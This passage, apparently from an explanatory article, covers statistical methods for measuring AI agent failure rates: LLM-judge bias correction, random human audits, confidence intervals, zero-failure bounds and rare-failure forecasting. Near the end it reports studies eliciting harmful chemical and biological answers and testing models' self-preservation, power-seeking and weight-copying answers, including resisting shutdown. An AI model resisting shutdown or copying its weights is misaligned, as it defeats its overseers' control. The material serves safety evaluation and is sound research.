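The correction subtracts the old false-alarm rate and divides by the old Se + Sp − 1, so D is divided by it too:

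corrected rate − true rate = D / (Se_old + Sp_old − 1)

In the example, the judge would have marked 24 of the new version's runs if it had behaved as before, but it marked 12, so D is −3 points. The old Se + Sp − 1 is 0.78, so the error is −3/0.78, or −3.9 points, which is the difference between the estimated 1.1% and the true 5%. With a poor judge whose Se + Sp − 1 is only 0.25, the same D would have produced an error of −12 points.

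Reusing the old error rates can help if the versions differ greatly and the judge treats them alike, because it restores the true size of the gap. It does most harm when the versions are close. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* proves that this magnification affects any method that shares one set of error rates between models. In one of its examples, from a multiple-choice exam, the shared correction indicated with high confidence that the less accurate model was the better one. The paper recommends estimating the judge's Se + Sp − 1 separately for each model before sharing error rates between them. On the biology questions, this value for one judge was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's.

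### Thirty-five coding agents and three judges

Li measured the problem on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which coding agents fix real software issues and each fix is checked with the project's own tests. The study used 250 of the issues and 35 public submissions that shared the same simple harness. Before collecting any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of old and new versions to compare, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Li then gave three judge models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol) each issue and the agent's patch, without the test results, and had them judge whether the patch resolved the issue. Comparing the 20 pairs under each of the three judges gave 60 comparisons. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was left out of the main analysis because of an outage.

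The judges ranked the 35 agents roughly as the tests did, but they often accepted failed patches. For the median agent, Gemini and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66% of failed patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the better half of the agents 21–26 percentage points more often than from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern in eight agents with a different harness, but neither dataset can establish that an agent's ability causes the difference.

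Without any correction, the judges misjudged the difference between two versions by an average of 3.8 points. Correcting with the old version's error rates raised this to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The correction divides by Se + Sp − 1, which had a median between 0.19 and 0.38 for each judge, so it multiplied any change in the judge's behaviour by roughly three to five. Dividing by such a small number also magnifies chance errors, but these explain only part of the increase. In simulations where the judge treated all versions alike, the correction multiplied the average error by about 1.5 to 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. The increase in average error was smaller for Claude Opus 5.5, from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the patches it did assess.

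In eight of the 60 comparisons, a developer relying on the judge would have announced an upgrade that the tests could not establish. In one, a new configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 0.4 points fewer issues than its predecessor, with a confidence interval of about five points either way, but GPT-6 Sol, as judge, scored it 9.6 points higher. The upgrades may still have been real, since in six of the eight the test results also pointed towards an improvement. In three other comparisons, the judges missed an improvement that the tests did establish. These counts are weaker evidence than the errors above, because a simulated judge that treated all versions alike disagreed with the tests even more often.

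The worst reversal came from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. In its retail tasks, the final state of the database showed GPT-4o succeeding 9 points less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better. The benchmark's policy forbids an agent to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this in every conversation. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in about a third of the cases where it rejected a successful Claude conversation, but never when it rejected a successful GPT-4o conversation. The database check ignores the rule, so the judge and the check were measuring different things, and the agents' different habits affected the judge's scores.

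### What carries over to safety labels

These labels all record whether an agent completed its task. The formula for the error also applies to safety labels, since it assumes only that each run has one of two true labels and that the judge sometimes mislabels runs. But the error sizes measured for task completion can't be assumed for safety labels. A more capable agent's unsafe runs may look more innocent to a judge, as its failed patches did, but this is a conjecture.

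There is evidence that a judge's errors on safety labels vary with the agent. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' study of office assistants, the judge raised more false alarms on replies written with memory than on those without it. If a company treated memory as an upgrade and corrected the new violation rate using the judge's error rates on replies without memory, it would estimate a rate of about 32%, when the true rate was 21%. This correction would overstate the increase in violations by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 9 with no correction.

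A judge's errors can also change because the new version fails in different ways. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in the work of medical agents and found that a judge's reliability depended on the type of error. The medically trained MedGemma 27B did worse than the general-purpose Gemma 3 27B, particularly on medication doses. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), the judge tended to miss subtle unsafe actions involving security and credentials that a programmed check detected. Suppose the office agent's judge catches nine in ten wrongful deletions but only three in ten leaked passwords. A new version that deletes less and leaks more would look safer than it is, even if the judge catches the same share of each kind of failure as before.

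The judge's instructions can also affect agents unequally. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions. The harmful-response rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and the rate varied by more than 13 points for four of the six models tested. Because the rate varied more for some models than others, the measured gap between two models depends partly on the wording. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) grades chat models against a fixed reference, partly so that shared judge errors cancel out, but notes that they may not cancel in every comparison.

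Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On τ-bench, GPT-6 Sol distorted the comparison in the opposite direction from the other three judges, so combining all four brought the result closer to the truth. On SWE-bench, a majority vote was slightly less accurate than the average single judge. *GAUGE* (2026), which also tested judges on pairs of customer-facing agents, found that the average of four judges picked the wrong agent in 27 of 87 close pairs, as often as the best single judge. Declining to rank pairs whose scores were too close to separate halved the error rate on the remaining pairs.

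### Auditing runs at random

People can correct the judge without assuming anything about its errors if they read a random sample of the new version's own runs. The procedure has four steps:

1. The judge labels all n runs. Let mᵢ be 1 if it marks run i unsafe and 0 if it doesn't. (A probability between 0 and 1 also works.)
2. The testers give each run a chance φᵢ of a human reading. The chances can differ, but none may be zero.
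3. They draw the runs by lot with those chances. Let Aᵢ be 1 if run i is drawn and 0 otherwise.
4. People label each drawn run, with Yᵢ equal to 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe.

The estimate is the judge's average plus a correction from the drawn runs:

R̂ = (1/n) × Σ [mᵢ + (Aᵢ/φᵢ) × (Yᵢ − mᵢ)]

A missed failure adds 1 to the count, a false alarm subtracts 1, and a correct label changes nothing. Dividing by φᵢ, the run's chance of being drawn for human review, makes each drawn run also represent similar runs that nobody read. If every run has a one-in-four chance of being drawn, each error that people find counts four times.

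Suppose the testers audit the new version from the table in this way. They will read about 100 of its 400 runs and find, on average, three of the 12 failures that the judge missed and one of its four false alarms. Because they read about a quarter of the runs, the correction is 4 × (3 − 1), or eight failures. Adding these to the 12 failures that the judge reported gives 20, the true number.

The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, provided the testers know each φᵢ and mᵢ doesn't depend on the human label of the same run. Run i always contributes mᵢ and, with probability φᵢ, also contributes a correction of (Yᵢ − mᵢ)/φᵢ. The expected correction is Yᵢ − mᵢ, so the run's expected total contribution is Yᵢ, the human label. A judge that labelled runs by tossing a coin would make the estimate less precise without biasing it. If the testers use the audit to improve the judge's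 predictions, they have to split the runs into groups and predict each group from labels in the others.

Statisticians call this augmented inverse-probability weighting. With equal chances, it is close to prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels instead:

R̂ = human rate in the audit + λ × (judge's rate on all runs − judge's rate on the audited runs)

The testers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts are uninformative, λ will be near zero and the estimate will be close to the plain average of the human verdicts.

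Ameur and colleagues compared random audits with a reused correction on a benchmark of four agents. The reused correction had a largest bias of 24.5 percentage points, even though it was given the judge's exact error rates for the runs it was calibrated on, and it never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. With random audits, the largest bias was below 0.3 percentage points, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 94–95% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the reused correction. The benchmark is semi-synthetic, and the method still needs tests on real agents with live judges. The 24.5-point bias therefore indicates how badly a reused correction can fail, but is little guide to its usual error. The audits' low bias is more general because it follows from random sampling.

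A tester could instead measure the judge's errors separately for each type of run, but this takes many labels. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues sorted runs into 48 types by length, task and number of tool calls. With 600 labelled runs from elsewhere, the types with enough labels covered only 21% of the target agent's runs, and the average error was 19 points. The error was still nearly 8 points with 4,800 labels, while auditing a random 12% of the agent's own runs reduced the error to 2 points.

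### Why reading only the marked runs fails

The quickest human check is to read only the runs that the judge marked and discard the false alarms. In the example, people would confirm 16 of the old version's 24 marked runs and 8 of the new version's 12. The confirmed rates are 4% and 2%, so the new version still seems twice as safe after human review. This check can't find the failures that the judge missed (four for the old version, 12 for the new), because nobody reads the unmarked runs.

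In the estimator, φᵢ = 0 for every unmarked run. Because those runs had no chance of being read, no weighting can make the marked runs represent them. Without further assumptions, the 12 readings establish only that between 8 and 396 of the new version's 400 runs are unsafe. The automated check on the coffee-ordering agent flagged nothing, so reviewing only flagged runs would have found none of its defects.

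Testers can still reasonably read marked runs more often than others, as long as each unmarked run has a known chance of being read. They could read all 12 marked runs and draw 88 of the other 388 by lot. Each missed failure they found among those 88 would then count as about 4.4 failures. Ameur and colleagues derive the most efficient allocation, in which a run's chance of being read has a set minimum and is otherwise proportional to √(m(1 − m)), where m is the estimated probability that the run is a failure. This concentrates the audit on the runs whose labels are most uncertain. A small random pilot can supply the first estimates of m.

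### What human checks cost and where they fall short

An audit uses human labels to correct the judge's failure rate, so mistakes in those labels carry over into the corrected rate. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators read 160 agent runs and gave the same safety label to 128 of them (80%). If human readers miss the same subtle leaks as the judge, the audited rate will be too low, and reading more runs won't fix that. Programmed tests can also be wrong. Li had another model review a sample of patches that had failed the tests but that most judges had accepted, and it judged the test result wrong for 23% of them. That model may be wrong too, and no human has yet reviewed the patches.

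For a comparison, Li recommends drawing tasks at random and labelling both versions' runs on each one. The judge then reduces the human work only slightly. With 80 labelled coding tasks, the confidence interval for the difference between two versions averaged 14.9 points wide using the labels alone and 14.2 points with the judge's help, which is 5% narrower. Without tuning λ, the judge widened the interval to 19.8 points. For web agents, the judge narrowed it by 13%. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so only the tasks where they differ help show which is better, and the judges were less accurate on those.

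The number of labels needed for a close comparison can therefore be large. Without a judge, the approximate number of task pairs needed to detect a true difference Δ with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, is

7.85 × (d − Δ²) / Δ²

where d is the share of tasks on which the two versions' results differ. For two coding agents with d = 25% and Δ = 5 points, Li gets about 778 tasks, or 613 with a fairly informative judge. Suppose the office agent's failure rate falls from 5% to 3% and the versions differ in 6% of paired runs. The formula gives about 1,170 pairs, so people would have to read more than 2,300 runs. Ten runs of the same scenario are not ten independent tests, which pushes the number higher still.

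Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for testers who keep reading runs until the result looks decisive. When Ameur and colleagues simulated audits of up to 3,000 runs and checked the interval after each run, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of audits. A confidence sequence, a wider interval designed for repeated checking, did so in 99.5%.

Random audits are least efficient when failures are rare. Suppose only two of the office agent's 400 runs were unsafe and the judge missed both. An audit of 100 randomly chosen runs would also miss both 56% of the time, and the corrected failure rate would then be the judge's own rate minus any false alarms the audit found. A larger audit can also miss rare failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that labelling 1,024 directly sampled outputs revealed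 no failures in most of its test cases.

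## What few or no observed failures can show

Even if every label is right and the office agent failed in 12 of its 400 runs, its true failure rate could differ from 3%. The agent's output varies, so another 400 runs might contain eight failures or 17. How far the true rate could be from 3% depends on the number of runs and how independent they are.

### The interval around 12 in 400

A confidence interval gives a range of true failure rates compatible with the result. The formula most testers know is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. For the office agent, the formula gives 1.3% to 4.7%.

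Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against using the central limit theorem (CLT) to calculate confidence intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. They simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates. With 100 questions per test, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and even less often in smaller tests. When failures are rare, the interval can extend below zero. When no failures are observed, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the true failure rate is zero.

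One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval, which for 95% confidence (z = 1.96) is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 failures in 400 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 1.7% to 5.2%. The 95% means that if the company repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

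Saying that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying in this particular interval requires a Bayesian calculation. The calculation starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each rate was before the test. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives almost the same range here.

### Ten runs of one scenario

The 1.7–5.2% interval assumes 400 independent runs, but the office agent made ten runs in each of 40 scenarios. If it deletes the only copy of the contracts in one run, it will probably do so in other runs of the same scenario, so the other nine runs add little information about how it behaves in other scenarios.

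The within-scenario correlation, ρ, measures this dependence. It is 0 if every scenario carries the same risk and 1 if the agent always fails in some scenarios and never in the rest. With k runs per scenario, n runs carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent runs. If ρ is 0.5, the office agent's 400 runs are worth 400/5.5, or about 73. Putting 73 into the Wilson formula widens the interval to about 0.9–9.8%.

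The table shows what other test designs would achieve with the same correlation and the same observed rate of 3%.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 73 | 0.9–9.8% |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 79 | 0.9–9.4% |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 133 | 1.2–7.5% |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 | 1.7–5.2% |

Making ten times as many runs of the same 40 scenarios barely narrows the interval. With ρ at 0.5, 40 scenarios can't provide more information than 80 independent runs, however many times they are repeated. Writing new scenarios takes more work than rerunning the existing ones, but it's the only way to learn much more about situations that the test doesn't contain.

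The correlation (ρ) of 0.5 is an assumption, and the office agent's results may imply a different value. If its 12 failures are spread evenly across the scenarios, ρ is close to zero. If ten come from the deleted contracts and two from the supplier's email, ρ is about 0.85, the runs provide about as much information as 46 independent runs, and the interval is 0.7–12.6%. That estimate of ρ is itself uncertain, since only two scenarios produced failures.

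*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of AI systems on coding problems, recommends starting with two or three runs per problem and reporting the correlation alongside the score. It recommends calculating intervals by resampling whole problems, never by pooling the runs. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, standard errors that account for repeated sampling can be more than three times as large as those testers usually report. For the office agent with ρ at 0.5, they are about 2.3 times as large.

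The usual correction, clustered standard errors, also relies on the central limit theorem. In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that it produced unreliable intervals when the test was small. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group of questions its own success rate had the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

How much repeats help also depends on what the company wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises a February 2026 report, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. More repeats will keep making the estimate more precise if the company cares only about these 40 scenarios. If the 40 stand for many others, the interval has to be wider because the testers might have picked a different 40. In NIST's data on 22 language models, some pairs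 of models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. A release decision nearly always concerns the wider population, since customers' mailboxes will differ from the testers'.

### When nothing fails

Suppose a later version of the agent completes 400 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, with n = 400. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

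(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 400 clean runs, the bound is 0.75%. The Wilson formula gives 0.95%, mainly because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error at the upper end. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need about three million clean independent runs.

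The rule of three slightly overstates the bound in small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports that an automated evaluator produced no false positives when checked on 20 components. The exact upper bound on the false-positive rate is 13.9%, while the rule gives 15%. The paper also reports no false positives across 54 combinations of component and test condition, which would lower the bound to 5.4%. It bases its safety claim on the 20 components and treats the 54 combinations as descriptive, which is sensible if the combinations overlap. Even for the 20 components, it claims only a bound on the error rate under its own sampling method.

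Clustering is harder to account for when no run fails, because the results are the same in all 40 scenarios and the testers can't use them to estimate ρ. They have to assume a value. With no correlation, the bound is 0.75%. If ρ is 0.5, the 400 runs are equivalent to about 73 independent runs, and the bound is about 4%. If each scenario either always fails or never does, the ten repeats add no information and the bound is 7.2%. The 4% figure is rough even if 0.5 is correct. The statistical model that Bowyer and colleagues use for clustered results would give about 2.5% for the same correlation. The testers could base their value for ρ on an earlier version of the agent that failed more often, provided that the new version's failures cluster in the same way.

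The formula often can't be applied to published results of zero failures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected zero or near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and the Gemini report counted a success if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts worked. None of these totals is a number of independent trials, which the formula requires. A developer could also round one failure in 2,500 runs to 0.0%.

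### Why very low rates are out of reach

Engineers met this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. Critical aircraft systems were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that if a program has run for some time without failing, and the tester has no other relevant knowledge, there is an even chance that it will run for as long again before its first failure. The tester would therefore have to observe a billion hours without failure to conclude that the program has an even chance of running for another billion.

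By the same reasoning, if the office agent completes 400 independent runs without a failure, and all failure rates were equally plausible beforehand, the chance that it completes another 400 without a failure is almost exactly 50%.

Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A good estimate would require more than one failure, but observing just one would take on average more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

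A clean test, meaning one with no failures, can't distinguish a very good agent from a perfect one. An agent that fails once in 100,000 runs will pass a 400-run test without a failure 99.6% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any limit on the number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result can't be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. The theorem applies separately to each rule for counting harm. The office agent's testers could also count fraudulent payments that it prepares and then cancels. These may be common enough to measure, but the testers would have to extrapolate from their rate to estimate the rate of completed fraudulent payments.

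Butler and Finelli's argument has an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in real use but can process test inputs quickly, which makes them much easier to test. They calculated that a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input would need only 16 days of testing. They thought such systems were outside their subject, because flight controls receive at least ten inputs a second. An office agent is closer to the exception, because testers don't have to wait for real invoices to arrive and can run many copies of the agent at once. If a run takes ten minutes and the company can operate 1,000 copies, three million runs take about three weeks.

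So computing time may not be the main obstacle. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their argument after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubts are whether the test equipment works and whether the check on each result is correct. For the office agent, that check is the judge, and even a judge with a specificity of 99.99% would wrongly mark about 300 of three million safe runs as failures. The runs would also have to be independent, which could require millions of different scenarios. Software would have to write them, and they would probably all leave out the same things.

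Littlewood and Strigini also object to being cited for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, which they never proposed. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, so a much stronger claim may be justified when a simple program can check an agent's every action than when only a lawyer would notice its mistakes.

### What prior evidence can add

A Bayesian would reply that testers usually know something about the likely failure rate before the test. The company may have used a similar agent for years, or know that the payment tool rejects account numbers missing from an approved list. A prior can include this knowledge, and a short test with no failures might then be enough to support a low rate.

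The mathematics allows this, but Littlewood and Strigini show how little the test may contribute. In their 1993 example, the requirement is an even chance that a program runs for a million hours before failing, and the testers can observe only 1,000 hours. They describe the tester's belief about the failure rate with a standard family of curves that has two adjustable numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of at least t more is

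[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ

With a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, the probability after the test is 50%, as required, but it was already 45.8% before the test. Other choices of a and b that meet the requirement can make the test matter even less. With a = 0.5, for example, the starting probability has to be 49.9%. The tester's final belief in a million-hour program therefore comes mainly from what he believed before the test.

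The office agent has a similar problem. Suppose its predecessor handled 100,000 comparable jobs without paying a fraudster, and the new version has passed 400 independent test runs. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the new version's failure rate of about 0.003% if the old record counts in full, and 0.75% if it doesn't count at all. The company's view of how similar the two versions are can therefore change the bound by a factor of 250, and the 400 test runs provide little evidence about whether that view is right.

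Littlewood and Strigini saw no good way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, and this seems especially hard for a retrained language model. A long record of good products also gives limited assurance about the next one. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the tester began with no opinion about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good releases in a row, that chance is 11/12, so the next release has about an 8% chance of falling short.

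Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the benchmark results determine the error bars. They accept that an informative prior can narrow an interval, but warn that the choice of prior may be arbitrary and introduce bias.

Prior evidence is still useful. The approved list of account numbers is a good reason to expect few fraudulent payments, and the company can check it separately by trying to pay unlisted accounts directly. But the company shouldn't claim that 400 runs of the agent established the resulting low rate. Readers need to see the prior, the reasons for it, and the bound from the test alone.

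### After the fixes

Most developers would respond to the office agent's 12 failures by retraining it or changing its instructions until it stopped deleting the contracts and paying the fraudster, and would then run the 40 scenarios again. If the agent passes all 400 runs, the rule of three seems to give an upper bound of 0.75% on the failure rate, or about 4% after allowing for clustering.

Neither bound is valid, because the developers used these scenarios to decide what to fix. For example, an agent might face 1,000 equally common situations at work. If it always fails in 25 of them, fails one time in five in another 25, and never fails in the rest, its true failure rate is 3%. A random sample of 40 situations will contain, on average, one situation of each failing kind, and running each of the 40 ten times would then give the same 12 failures in 400 as before. If the developers fix only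 the two situations they found, the test will show no failures, although the true rate will have fallen only to 2.9%.

A better repair might also prevent failures in similar situations. If it fixed half of the situations where the agent still fails, the true failure rate would be about 1.4%, but the old test would still show no failures. The 40 scenarios remain useful for checking that the repairs still work in later versions, but they no longer measure the remaining failure rate.

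Testing and repairing a system also becomes less productive over time, because frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system under test, the estimated average time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.6, while the total testing time grew by a factor of nearly 12. The estimates came from statistical models designed for programs under repair, which usually assume that every fix works.

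A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except by running the repaired program for a long time without failure. A change to an agent's training can affect its behaviour well outside the scenario that prompted the change, so the company can't safely count the old version's failure-free runs toward the new version's total.

To measure the remaining failure rate, the company needs scenarios that played no part in the repairs. It could write 80 at the start and keep a random half unseen until the agent is ready for release. In the example with 1,000 situations, a fresh set of 40 would still show a failure rate of about 3% on average after the two narrow repairs. About one such set in seven would miss the problem because it contained no failures by luck.

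The sealed scenarios lose their value once developers see which ones the agent failed and fix those failures too. Keeping the details secret doesn't solve this if the company can try again. An agent with a 5% chance of wrongly passing one test has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from an international network of government bodies, recommends varied test items and notes that keeping them private reduces the risk that a model has trained on them. It also calls for evaluators to record each change they make to a test between runs, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The document is mainly about capability tests and does not cover how to interpret results. NIST's new evaluation programme uses datasets that model developers can't access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation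 Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### Reporting the best of many versions

A developer may test 20 candidate versions of the office agent and release the one with the fewest failures. Suppose that all 20 have a true failure rate of 3% and each completes 400 independent runs. The released version will typically have had about six failures, or 1.5%, so the developer will seem to have halved the failure rate by choosing well.

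The confidence interval doesn't account for picking the best of 20 versions. With five failures in 400, the Wilson interval has an upper limit of 2.9%, just below the true rate. A single version would have five or fewer failures only 2% of the time, but the best of 20 would about 32% of the time. Readers who see only the best version's result can't tell that there were 19 others.

One remedy is to widen the interval to allow for the number of versions, and *evalci* includes such corrections for comparing many models. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error by the number of versions. With 20 versions, the upper bound after zero failures rises from about 3/n to about 6/n, so 400 independent runs without a failure give an upper bound of 1.5% instead of 0.75%.

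The company could instead use the first 400 runs only to choose a version, then test that version alone on sealed scenarios. This requires another round of testing, but the ordinary interval applies to the second result no matter how many versions the company compared, as long as it reports that result whatever it is.

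## Forecasting rare failures at deployment scale

A released office agent may do more jobs in an hour than its testers ran in a month, so a failure too rare to appear in the test can become a daily event. Some rare failures, such as paying an invoice twice, matter because they add up, while a single failure of another kind, such as losing a firm's only backup, does more damage than all the rest together. To forecast double payments, testers need only the small probability of one per job and the large number of jobs. For lost backups, they also have to measure severity, which a failure rate leaves out.

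### One failure in 100,000 jobs

The chance of at least one failure in N independent jobs is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the chance that one job fails. An agent that fails on average once in 100,000 jobs will almost certainly pass a 400-run test, but it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100,000 jobs. The average number of failures in 100,000 jobs is one, but some batches of that size contain several and 37% contain none. In a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) equate the chance of at least one failure with the average number of failures, N × p, but this approximation works only when N × p is far below 1. At a million jobs a day, the agent would average ten failures a day and have a day without any about once in 60 years.

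Failures with a shared cause don't follow this pattern. Suppose the agent fails only when a new fraud campaign reaches its customers, and each campaign leads to 100 wrong payments. The average can still be ten wrong payments a day, but about nine days in ten would pass without one. A company that monitored the released agent for a week would have an even chance of seeing no failures.

### Extending a line from the ten riskiest inputs

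These calculations assume that p is known, but 400 clean runs show only that p is probably below 0.75%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to forecast failures among far more inputs than testers can try. Their method uses each input's elicitation probability, which is the share of outputs that would show the unwanted behaviour if the model were sampled repeatedly. Testers can measure this probability even when it is small.

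Testing each input only once can miss many failures. Angell and colleagues gave the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When the model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal random sampling, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

If n inputs have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each runs once, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Much of this risk often comes from the few riskiest inputs, so Jones and colleagues forecast how risky the worst input will be as n grows:

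1. Draw m inputs at random from the kind the model will receive in use, and measure each one's elicitation probability p.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p, from −2.22 for 0.01% to −1.93 for 0.1% and 0.37 for 50%.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note S, the share of the sample that scores at least as high. In a sample of 1,000, S is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
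4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. For a deployment with n inputs, set S to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a. (The paper prints this formula with the sign of b reversed.)
6. Convert the score back to a probability: p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. The largest values in samples from many distributions have distributions of their own, which tend towards one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, which makes ln S approximately linear in the tail.

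Suppose the office agent's testers measure p for 1,000 mailboxes, each with an invoice and a message about new bank details. On the fitted line, one mailbox in 100 has a p of at least 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.1%, so a is about −8.0 and b about −22.4. On this line, −ln p falls by a quarter each time n grows tenfold.

| Number of mailboxes | Forecast chance that the riskiest one leads to a wrong payment |
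|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% |

The forecast is sensitive to the few points it is based on. If the line had passed through 0.3% at one mailbox in 1,000, with the other point unchanged, the forecast for 100,000 mailboxes would be 10% instead of 2%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first forecast misuse. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, they had a model write 100,000 prompts designed to extract the answer. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both were to reply with a specific harmful sentence. A model can calculate the probability of a fixed sentence in a single pass, so this required no repeated sampling. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how likely the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts was to produce the harmful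 sentence.

The forecasts, which fit a curve to only the ten highest scores, were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline fitted to the whole sample. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The average error was much larger, about 50-fold. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. In many of these cases, the forecast and the true value were probably both negligible, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The average error fell from about 100-fold with 100 prompts to about 22-fold with 1,000.

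Real misuse doesn't depend on one exact sentence, so the researchers also sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key term, such as a necessary ingredient. Forecasts from these counts extended only to 10,000 prompts and were off by a factor of 1.5 on average. Forecasts that assumed the riskiest later prompt would be no worse than the riskiest in the sample were off by a factor of about 3.

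For the tests most relevant to agents, the researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under these prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions, 41 about seeking power, 33 about self-preservation and 33 about copying its own weights or other important information elsewhere. One question asked whether it would resist or accept a temporary shutdown for an update. The elicitation probability was the chance that it chose the misaligned option.

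Forecasts for the riskiest system prompt were off by an average factor of 1.15, compared with 1.3 for the log-normal baseline. These errors are far smaller than in the misuse result, but the probability of picking one of two options is less likely to be tiny, which leaves less room for large ratios. When no prompt in the sample had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would most want a forecast, the average factor was 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the baseline. Forecasts of the share of system prompts that would push the model past a 50% chance of giving the misaligned answer were off by an average factor of about 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the baseline.

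None of these tests involved tools. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions might not reflect behaviour on open-ended prompts. A model that selects the answer accepting a shutdown might still circumvent one during a task. The models also date from 2024, and the forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many inputs as the sample. The researchers expect the method to extend to billions of inputs, but checking that would be too expensive.

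### Which assumptions fail for agents

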